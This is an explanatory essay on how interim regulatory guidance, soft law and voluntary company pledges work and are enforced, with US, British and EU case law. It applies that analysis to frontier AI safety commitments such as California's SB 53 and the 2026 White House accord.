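# Interim guidance for fast-moving technology, and what it means for frontier AI safety commitments

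## What interim guidance is and why regulators use it

Interim guidance is advice or expectations that a public body publishes while no specific binding rule exists. A binding rule is a statute, or a regulation made under a statute, whose breach carries a legal penalty. Regulators have relied on guidance in fields such as genetic engineering, drones and online safety. Companies have often added voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required.

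AI companies now face both voluntary commitments and binding rules. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the one-page accord sets out no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). California could already fine some of these companies under its law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature), better known as SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework,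 a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue for.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Lawyers use the term soft law for norms that are meant to shape conduct but that no court or agency can directly enforce. In *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023) list guidelines, recommendations, codes of conduct, standards and technical notices among its forms, and say that scholars have never settled on a definition. Six instruments are enough for the cases that follow. The times in the table are approximate, and those in the middle rows vary considerably by country and subject.

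| Instrument | Who writes it | Time to make | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company, sometimes with a government as host | Days to months | The company, at any time |
| Industry code | A trade association, standards body or group of companies | Months to years | The body that wrote it; members can also leave |
| Agency guidance | Agency staff | Weeks to a year or so | The agency, often on the orders of a new government |
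| Guidance to which a statute gives weight | An agency or standards body writes the document; a legislature gives it weight | As for guidance, plus the time the statute takes | The author can revise the document; the legislature can remove its weight |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Usually a year or more | The agency, by making a new regulation; a court; the legislature |
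| Statute | A legislature | Months to many years | The legislature; a court, on constitutional grounds |

A government's presence at the signing does not make a pledge more binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the company leaders had drafted the White House principles themselves, and that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described the result as voluntary commitments that set expectations. An industry code differs mainly in that competitors may notice when a member cheats.

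Agency guidance carries more weight than either because the agency usually has some power over the reader. A company that ignores an agency's advice on one subject may need its approval on another. Guidance can also announce enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to apply a rule it says it could apply, which gives the reader a strong reason to stay within the stated conditions. In the United States, an agency can issue guidance without the public notice and comment that normally precede a legislative rule, which is a regulation with the force of law. Skipping that step is much of the reason guidance is faster to issue, and it also accounts for much of the litigation over agencies that treat their own guidance as binding.

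Statutes give weight to non-binding documents in several ways, some much stronger than others. SB 53 contains a mild version, which requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework but leaves it considerable discretion over what to adopt. A newer California law, SB 813, sets up voluntary audits of AI systems, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A safe harbour is stronger still, because following a named code or standard then protects a company from liability or counts as compliance. Under a safe harbour in SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A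 developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, and following it counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules. Once the developer has made that declaration, any failure to meet the federal document violates state law, even though the document is not binding on its own.

SB 53 gives some idea of how long a statute takes. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative tracker's record of the bill, shows that it was introduced on 7 January 2025 and signed on 29 September, less than nine months later. But the whole effort spanned two sessions, because the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California bills normally wait until the following January,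 Moses notes, unless they carry an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. Federal law can also displace state statutes, which is called pre-emption. Congress has tried to pre-empt state AI rules and has so far failed.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

One reason not to go straight to a statute is the pacing problem: a technology changes and spreads faster than lawmakers can write rules for it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that it would be irresponsible to wait for legislation while the technology's effects arrive. In a recent example from Congress, Johnson told reporters after the White House meeting that the legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", according to Duball's *White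 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Speed is only part of the explanation there, though. Johnson also blamed a lack of consensus, and *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes federal AI bills as stuck in partisan conflict. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act, dates from 2024, and its sponsor reintroduced it in December 2025 without getting a floor vote. California's nine months suggest that a legislature that agrees on what it wants can keep up fairly well. Where lawmakers cannot agree, the pace of technology may be a more comfortable explanation for the delay than their disagreement.

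The other answer, which would hold even if a legislature could act overnight, is the Collingridge dilemma, set out in 1980 by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains the dilemma in terms of knowledge and control. Early on, designs are still easy to change, but most harms show up only after people have deployed the technology at scale and rearranged their lives around it. Later the harms are visible, but the firms, workers and customers who depend on the technology will fight to keep it as it is. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* points out that in the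 early period, only the people building the technology may have what knowledge exists. A regulator who wants that knowledge would then have to get it from them.

The UCLA article tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often did gain control later. Car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone regulated their exhaust, and then the cars got cleaner. The article attributes the successes partly to risks that arise in familiar ways. A factory process may be new, for example, but chemists already understand the pollutants it produces. Nuclear power and civil aviation lacked that advantage but did well because a small number of competent operators could build redundancy into everything they did. The hard cases are newly identified kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies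 whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. There is a strong case that general-purpose AI belongs in the last group.

California's policymakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma: if governments respond to AI too early, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, they leave society exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a partial solution because it makes companies disclose their risk practices and report serious incidents, and the state can use what it learns in later rules.

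### What defenders and critics of guidance say

Defenders of guidance start from these two timing problems. An agency can issue guidance quickly and amend it when the technology changes. It can also experiment, keeping what works and dropping what does not, which Marchant thinks is much harder with hard law that legislators may have passed before anyone understood the subject. Guidance can apply across borders, and the companies it covers help write it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom read on to his remedies, which included making decisions that people can correct later and keeping several technical options open. The first remedy lends some support to guidance, which is among the easiest public decisions to correct.

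Marchant also argues that soft law, besides being fast, can have consequences for those who ignore it. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and few scientists can do without publishing. Courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has generally accepted, and insurers can refuse to cover it. Companies may also follow voluntary guidelines just to keep a government from writing stricter rules, which is why Marchant considers such guidelines promising for automated vehicles.

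Marchant also provides the best figure for the case against soft law. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, he collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Without one, outsiders could not tell whether a promise had been kept, though its absence does not prove that any promise was broken. The count dates from 2021, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. Marchant accepts that guidelines work best when following them is profitable, as with standards that make products compatible, and that AI guidelines often ask companies to give up profit instead. Compliance is then likely to be uneven, with the most careful companies bearing the cost.

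A separate objection concerns accountability. Eliantonio and colleagues warn that using soft law in place of legislation can sideline parliaments and the public, and that global agreements of this kind often lack a clear chain of responsibility. The concern is greater when companies help draft expectations for themselves. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California governor Gavin Newsom accuses the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The recommendations he released with that statement would go further than SB 53, which largely leaves each developer to write its own safety standards, by having the state set baseline standards for AI companies.

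Guidance is also easy to reverse. Liu remarks that executive orders are "easily canceled with a signature", and the Trump administration recently rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight and turned the government's AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two camps are describing the same property of guidance here, because the flexibility that lets an agency fix a mistake quickly also lets its successor withdraw the whole document just as quickly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with evidence.

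Defenders of hard law can fairly reply that statutes can also be designed for updating as regulators learn. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. But this is an argument for better statutes, and it doesn't address the harder problem with a long interim period, which is that guidance stays easy to change while the technology does not. Companies build, invest and hire on the assumption that the guidance is all there will be. The largest AI firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and each year of that spending adds to the constituency that Collingridge expected to resist control. If an interim period produces no evidence, or produces evidence that nobody acts on, regulators lose the time when the technology would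 have been easy to steer.

### How an interim period can end

Eliantonio and colleagues report that Fabien Terpan, who wrote a chapter of their handbook, proposes sorting soft law by its relation to hard law. Pre-law comes before a binding rule, post-law elaborates on an existing one, and para-law runs alongside hard law. Regulators present interim guidance as pre-law. Whether a binding rule follows depends on what happens later, and there are five outcomes to look for.

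Guidance or a voluntary commitment can harden, or acquire binding force, in three ways. A legislature can pass a statute, as California did when it made it a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, which some AI developers were already doing voluntarily. An agency can issue a regulation under powers it already has. Finally, a funder or customer can make compliance a condition of funding or a contract, even though the text itself stays formally voluntary.

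The cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose history Liu traces, took this last route. President Obama ordered it in 2013, NIST published it in 2014, and a statute that year kept it explicitly voluntary. In 2016, without any new law, officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. The next year an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework. Agencies that did badly risked having their technology budgets flagged or cut. Contractors followed the agencies they served, and many private firms adopted the framework as their default.

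Guidance can also remain voluntary for a long time. Twelve years after publication, the same NIST framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, even though federal agencies have to use it and states such as Ohio and Utah have written it into safe harbours against data breach lawsuits. Whether a document has hardened can therefore depend on who is using it.

The fifth outcome is lapse, in which guidance or a commitment ends through withdrawal, expiry or neglect and nothing binding replaces it. Withdrawal is easier to date than neglect because it leaves a signed record. The Obama administration published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 as a voluntary code that it hoped would be enacted, but Liu reports that no member of Congress sponsored the 2015 draft bill.

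## When courts treat regulator guidance as binding

Courts can give guidance legal weight that no legislature chose to give it. In the United States, the question usually arises when someone claims that an agency has made a binding rule without following the required procedure. A judge who agrees will normally strike the document down. British and EU judges more often hold a public body to guidance that it has published or that a statute requires it to consider. A regulator in any of the three systems cannot fine a company merely for departing from advice, but it has other ways to act.

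### The American test for guidance that binds in practice

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final version. The text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts "interpretative rules, general statements of policy" and rules about an agency's own organization from this process. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads an existing statute or regulation. A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. Neither has the force of law. Ronald Levin suggests in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption* that disputes over this exemption may be the most litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts.

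Anyone who wants a court to throw out a guidance document will therefore argue that it is a legislative rule. The Congressional Research Service (2016) describes two ways for judges to decide whether it is. Under the formal approach, they ask whether the agency could punish someone for breaching the document itself. Under the functional approach, they ask whether officials treat the matter as settled in practice, whatever the document's legal status.

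The functional approach owes much to a 1987 case about contaminated corn, Community Nutrition Institute v. Young. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set "action levels" for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces, without taking public comments. Quimbee's case summary, *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, explains that producers who sold corn above the level risked enforcement. Consumer groups sued, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies, agreed with them that the levels were legislative rules. The FDA would still have had to prove in court that a shipment was adulterated, and showing that it exceeded the level would not have been enough. But the majority gave more weight to the agency's mandatory wording and to the fact that producers had to ask for exceptions, which they would not have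 needed if the levels had been mere advice.

Judge Kenneth Starr, who dissented in part, preferred to ask whether the document would have legal force in a later case. The aftermath gives his view some support. Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* records that in 1990 the FDA recast its action levels as guidelines for its own prosecutors, which bound neither the agency nor the industry. Although the consumer groups had won their case, the contamination limits ended up with less legal force than before.

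The D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) carried the functional approach further. Under a 1992 regulation of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), states had to add periodic monitoring to a factory's air pollution permit if the underlying emission standard required none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a guidance document that told states to review standards that already required some monitoring and to demand more where it fell short. Power companies and trade associations sued. The court held that guidance binds "for all practical purposes" if, for example, an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe that their permits depend on following it. The EPA pointed to a closing paragraph disclaiming any intention to create enforceable rights. The judges called that boilerplate, since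 the agency had ended all its guidance with the same language since 1991, and found that the rest read like an edict. The EPA would have to amend its regulation to get the wider monitoring.

Fourteen years later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, let a similar document stand in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). In 2011 the EPA had recommended a limit on the electrical conductivity of streams near Appalachian coal mines, which indicates how salty the water is, and told its staff to raise the matter with the states that issue permits. The court gave the most weight to the guidance's actual legal effect. States could ignore it, the EPA had filled it with caveats, and officials could not base an enforcement action on it. The Federal Aviation Administration tested that last limit when it tried to fine the drone pilot Raphael Pirker. The judges accepted that mining companies might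 feel pressure to conform, since they could guess what would get them a permit. But the guidance did not require the companies to do anything, so they had to wait until a permit was refused and then challenge the refusal. The EPA would then have to defend its decision as if it had never issued the guidance.

Lawyers and judges find the two decisions hard to reconcile. In another case, the D.C. Circuit (2019) admitted that "predictable answers have eluded courts and commentators" on how to classify agency documents. An agency can do a good deal to protect itself by writing "may" instead of "will" and spreading caveats through the text, but courts sometimes look past the wording. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1994 case that the Federal Communications Commission lost over a schedule of fines it had called a policy statement. The commission had applied the schedule about 300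 times and claimed to have departed from it in only eight cases, and the court did not accept most of those as real departures. Such decisions are rare, partly because a company that sues over new guidance has no enforcement record to show the judge.

### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Guidance that survives this test may still influence how a judge interprets a statute. The standard comes from Skidmore v. Swift & Co., a 1944 Supreme Court case about overtime pay. According to Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024), the Court held that the views of the official who administered the wage law could guide courts but did not control them. Their weight would depend on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, how sound its reasoning was, and whether it had been consistent over time.

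From 1984 to 2024, the Chevron decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a stronger rule than Skidmore. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use their own independent judgment about what a statute means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Jacobi and Mickel observe that Skidmore, once a fallback, thereby became the main basis on which courts consider an agency's view. The change weakened guidance less than regulations, because courts had often refused Chevron deference to guidance anyway, as the D.C. Circuit remarked in the coal case. Agencies now have one less reason to go through the slower, full procedure, because they can no longer count on a court to accept their reading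 of the statute if they do.

An agency can also reverse its guidance with little formal process. The Department of Labor issued letters in 1999 and 2001 saying that mortgage loan officers had a right to overtime pay, then reversed its position in 2006 and again in 2010, as the Supreme Court set out in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association. The industry relied on a D.C. Circuit doctrine that an agency had to take public comments before significantly revising an interpretive rule. SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* records that all nine justices rejected the doctrine in March 2015 because it imposed a requirement beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency therefore does not need to take comments before abandoning an interpretation that it could issue without them. Repeated reversals weaken an agency's position under Skidmore, however, because consistency is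 one of the factors that give its view weight. Perez also left in place the rule that an agency cannot use guidance to amend a regulation.

### Why firms obey guidance that does not bind them

Few disputes about guidance reach a judge, so case law is a poor record of how companies respond to it. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people across eight fields of US regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter of the interviewees worked for agencies, nearly half for industry, and most of the rest for unions and non-governmental organizations. Parrillo began with contacts at a federal body that studies administrative procedure and asked each person who else knew the subject. The interviews covered the EPA and the FDA in the most depth.

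Critics of guidance turned out to have a real grievance, in that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow it. Parrillo traces the pressure to four sources:

- A firm may need the agency's approval for something valuable, such as a permit, and will not risk a delay or a refusal over a point in the guidance.
- A firm under constant inspection expects to break some rule sooner or later, and builds up goodwill in advance.
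- Corporate compliance officers have careers and training that favour good relations with the regulator.
- An enforcement case can be so costly, whoever wins it, that a firm would rather never attract one.

The pressure to follow guidance varies widely by field. Interviewees reported that firms were less likely to follow it in, for example, consumer protection under the Federal Trade Commission and workplace safety outside the largest firms, where most of the four sources of pressure are weak or absent. If so, guidance for a product that doesn't need approval should be fairly easy to ignore, unless the government has some other power over the company. Federal review of AI models raised the question of such power again in 2026.

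Parrillo also disputes the common view that agencies use guidance as a trick to avoid rulemaking. Congress created most of the pressure when it designed the permit and enforcement systems. Officials who refuse to make exceptions often do so because a firm's competitors would complain of favouritism, or because they lack the staff to evaluate each request. Parrillo thinks the best remedy is for agencies to explain every exception in writing and offer it to anyone in the same position, but many lack the time and money to do this. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a Yale Law Journal study of three agencies, guidance cannot direct an agency's own staff unless it binds them to some extent. Parrillo thinks binding staff in this way is lawful as long as a firm can reach a senior official who has the authority to depart from the guidance.

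Parrillo's interviews cannot show how often firms give in, because he did not draw a random sample. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 had once worked in it, which may have made them kinder about officials' motives. But the four sources of pressure would operate whatever officials intended, so the explanation for why firms comply does not depend much on the interviewees' candour.

### When pressure reaches a firm's business partners

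A regulator can also pressure an organization through its banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, issued guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that Vullo had also privately told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that the department would be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

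In May 2024, the Supreme Court held unanimously in NRA v. Vullo that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize an organization and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over third parties to punish or suppress speech they dislike. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges can consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. The Court ruled against Vullo even though some of the NRA's insurance products broke New York law.

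The decision offers limited protection. It concerns pressure aimed at speech, so it does little for a company whose only objection to a safety recommendation is its cost. The case also reached the Court before any trial, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Decades of discretion and a day of withdrawals

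Firms need no pressure to follow guidance that relaxes a rule. Parrillo points out that the people the rule protects may lose, and that they seldom appear in individual cases to ask for stricter treatment. A long-running American example is laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. They include many genetic and cancer tests. The FDA maintained that a 1976 statute on medical devices covered them, but for decades it used its enforcement discretion not to apply most device requirements.

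Meanwhile the tests became more complex and laboratories built large businesses on them. In 2014 the FDA issued draft guidance proposing to phase in oversight, but it set the plan aside after the 2016 election. Bills in Congress that would have settled the question did not pass. In May 2024 the FDA issued a regulation that would have ended its general enforcement discretion in stages over four years.

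Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, vacated the regulation, which ended its legal effect. Jordan held that the tests are professional services, not "devices" under the statute, and that under Loper Bright he did not have to defer to the FDA's view of its own powers. On his reading, Congress had never given the FDA the power that it had for decades claimed to have but chosen not to use. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA formally restored the old text of its regulations.

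The FDA might have lost in the 1990s too, because Jordan's argument rested mainly on the words of the statute. But an early case would have settled whether the agency had the authority while the industry was small, and Congress could have responded before thousands of tests depended on the answer. Enforcement discretion let the FDA put off finding out. It also created the constituency that fought the rule, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

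Withdrawing guidance takes far less effort than undoing a regulation. On 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders and other financial firms, withdrew 67 policy statements, interpretive rules, advisory opinions and other documents in a single notice. Some dated back to 2011. The bureau did not take public comments first, and after Perez it did not need to. It said that it would keep reviewing the documents and might retain some, but that nobody should rely on them in the meantime. The statutes and regulations that the documents explained stayed in force, so lenders' legal duties did not change, but lenders and their customers lost the bureau's explanation of what those duties meant.

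### Public bodies and their own guidance in Britain and the EU

British judges have been more willing to hold the authorities to guidance. The leading case on guidance issued under a statute, R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust (2005), concerned a psychiatric patient whom Ashworth Hospital had kept in seclusion. A code of practice under the Mental Health Act 1983 called for a doctor to review such patients every four hours, but Ashworth's own policy allowed longer gaps as seclusion went on. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three votes to two that the hospital had acted lawfully. Lord Bingham said the code was guidance, not instruction, but much more than advice a hospital was free to follow or not. A hospital should depart from it only for cogent reasons, and a court should examine those reasons closely where the subject is as serious as this one. The majority thought Ashworth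 had such reasons because it looked after unusually dangerous patients and had considered the code with care. Parliament later added an express duty on hospitals to "have regard to" the code, the phrase British statutes usually use to give guidance this kind of weight.

An authority must also follow its own published policy unless it has good reason not to, as the Supreme Court held in R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2011). The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners while it arranged their deportation, but between 2006 and 2008 its officials secretly applied a different policy and detained nearly all of them. The court ruled that two of the men had therefore been detained unlawfully. They received only £1 each because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy too. The judges also repeated an older principle that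 an authority may not apply a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases.

That older principle resembles the American concern with closed minds, but the two countries treat departures from guidance differently. In the United States, a record of departures helps the agency because it shows that the guidance is not binding. A British authority that departs from its own guidance without a good reason has probably acted unlawfully.

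EU law takes a similar position, although recommendations have no binding force under the EU treaties. In Grimaldi (1989), a worker sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. European Commission recommendations encouraged governments to accept such claims. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave the worker no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to consider them, especially where the recommendations helped to interpret national law or supplemented binding EU rules.

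In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), makers of heating pipes challenged cartel fines that the Commission had calculated under its own 1998 guidelines. The Court held that the guidelines were not rules of law, but that the Commission had limited its discretion by publishing them. It could not depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The companies still lost, because they could reasonably have foreseen that the Commission might change how it set fines.

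In FBF v ACPR (2021), the French banking federation challenged guidelines from the European Banking Authority on how banks design and sell products to consumers. Under the regulation that created the authority, national supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines, and a supervisor that declines must explain why. France's supervisor had announced that it would comply. The Court of Justice still held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could ask the EU courts to annul them directly. But a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid, and the Court reviewed them in full and upheld them. The mining companies in the American coal case, by contrast, could not get a ruling until a permit had been refused.

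### One refusal in three legal systems

Suppose a regulator asks firms, in published guidance, to file a safety report a month before they release a new product. A statute bans unsafe products and lets the regulator investigate them, but no statute or regulation mentions the report. Every firm except one files it.

An American agency could not fine the firm for refusing to file the report. It could subpoena the safety data in an investigation, and it could sue if it had evidence that the product broke the statute, but it would have to prove the danger without relying on the guidance. If the firm needed a licence, the agency could refuse one because safety information was missing, provided that the statute itself justified the refusal. Rejecting every application that lacked a report would give the firm evidence that the guidance was an illegal rule. Officials could criticize the firm in public,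 but they would run a serious legal risk if they warned its insurers to drop it because it had attacked the guidance in the press. If the firm had publicly promised to file reports and then broken its promise, consumer protection law might offer another way to act against it. Otherwise the agency would have to issue a regulation requiring the report, and a court would decide for itself whether the statute allowed that.

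In Britain the regulator could not fine the firm for the refusal alone either, and Munjaz would not help the regulator much, because a duty to have regard to guidance usually falls on public bodies. Parliament can give guidance more legal weight against private firms. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer who is prosecuted and did not follow an approved code must show that it met the legal requirement in some other way. Under a similar provision, the missing report would count against the firm if the regulator prosecuted it over the product, but the firm could still win by proving that it had checked the product's safety by other means. If the regulator had published a policy of investigating every firm that failed to file, Lumba would require it to investigate this one unless it had good reason not to. The regulator would also have to listen to the firm's explanation.

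An EU regulator would likewise have to find a breach of binding law before fining the firm. National judges would have to consider the guidance when interpreting that law, which could hurt the firm in a borderline case. If the regulator had promised lighter treatment to firms that filed, it could refuse that treatment to this firm, but it would have to treat other firms in the same position alike. In a field with rules like those for banking, the firm would also have to make "every effort" to comply, and might have to report openly that it had not complied. If national law allowed, the firm could then challenge the national supervisor's decision to adopt the guidance and ask the judge to refer the question of the guidance's validity to the Court of Justice.

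## How a company's voluntary promise can be enforced

Proving that a company broke a voluntary promise is rarely enough to win a lawsuit. Plaintiffs do better if they can also show that the promise misled customers or investors, that the company lied about it to get government money, or that someone was hurt. The law they rely on long predates frontier AI, and much of it comes from disputes over privacy policies, labour codes and coal mines.

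### Why a pledge is usually not a contract

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in return for what it gets. Someone who reads a safety pledge on a company's website has given the company nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise for a person who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but few members of the public could show this kind of reliance and loss from a safety pledge.

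Privacy policies offer the closest comparison, because companies also publish them for everyone at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA, which was studying airline security, the names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries of its passengers. Passengers sued, arguing that the airline had broken the privacy policy on its website. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), a federal judge in North Dakota dismissed the case. The judge held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and that the passengers had not claimed that they had read the policy or that the breach had caused them any loss. The Department of Transportation dismissed a separate complaint that the airline had deceived its customers. Delta Air Lines later won a privacy case because its policy stated that it was not a contract, according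 to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

Even a promise inside a real contract may not help the people it is meant to protect. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included labour standards and a statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory inspections, to monitor them. Workers in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued, alleging that only 8 percent of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that inspectors were pressured to write good reports. In *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, assumed the allegations were true and still ruled against the workers. The contract set consequences for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect, and the judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to use it. A pledge that sets no consequence for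 the company making it, like the White House accord of September 2026, could be read the same way.

### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break this law by making a misleading statement even if it had no duty to say anything. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception. There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, whether or not it actually misled anyone. The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of safety claims. It generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, but it did object to a seller who called a television antenna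 an "electronic miracle".

Only the FTC can enforce section 5. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer statutes, and many of those statutes also let consumers sue.

The FTC has used section 5 against broken privacy promises for more than twenty years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC charged that it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser while telling them that their default settings would prevent it. According to JD Supra, Google had also told users that it belonged to an advertising industry group whose members must follow a code of conduct, and the FTC alleged that it had violated that code. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC (2019) said the company had undermined its users' choices "despite repeated promises" that they could control how it shared their information.

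Both companies paid because they had already settled with the FTC over earlier promises and were then accused of breaking those settlements. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties only if it violates that order. The Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's options further in 2021, when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route to federal court to win refunds for consumers.

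A company that breaks a voluntary promise can escape a fine the first time, as the dating app OkCupid did. Its privacy policy told users that it would share their data only in listed circumstances. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location data, because OkCupid's founders had invested in that company, and that OkCupid and its owner then spent years concealing it. The recipient was an AI firm, Clarifai, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. The settlement of March 2026 carried no fine. It prohibits the companies from misrepresenting their data practices in future, which the law already prohibited, but it means that a second deception could be expensive.

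Another drawback of relying on one agency is that it may not act. *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by the privacy campaign group EPIC, records that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. The agency opened its investigation only after news broke that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million users.

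State law can reach further. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories, and Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued it for false advertising. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, so the state's advertising laws could apply to them. Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year, before any court had decided whether the statements were false. Kasky could sue without having bought the shoes, but California's voters changed the law in 2004, and a private plaintiff there must now have lost money or property.

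*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye on AI companies' 2023 White House safety pledges, argues that the FTC could enforce at least some of them. Company leaders had affirmed the pledges in public, and several firms had repeated them on their own websites. Firms had earlier made similar claims about following a voluntary data transfer scheme between the United States and the EU, and the FTC brought numerous cases over those that were false.

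The FTC already treats deception law as applying to AI, but its recent interest is in AI systems' answers rather than companies' safety pledges. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a proposed FTC statement that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort a system's answers to serve undisclosed objectives. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that liability ordinarily requires a representation or promise, and that the major AI providers may not have made the one the FTC has in mind. That objection is much weaker against a safety pledge, which is an express promise.

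Materiality is harder to prove. A subscriber who uses a chatbot to draft emails might have made the same choice even knowing that its developer had skipped a promised test for help with biological weapons. Most of the people who would suffer from that omission are not customers. The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material would help the agency here, but its cases usually concern the buyer's safety, and a company would certainly argue that this difference matters.

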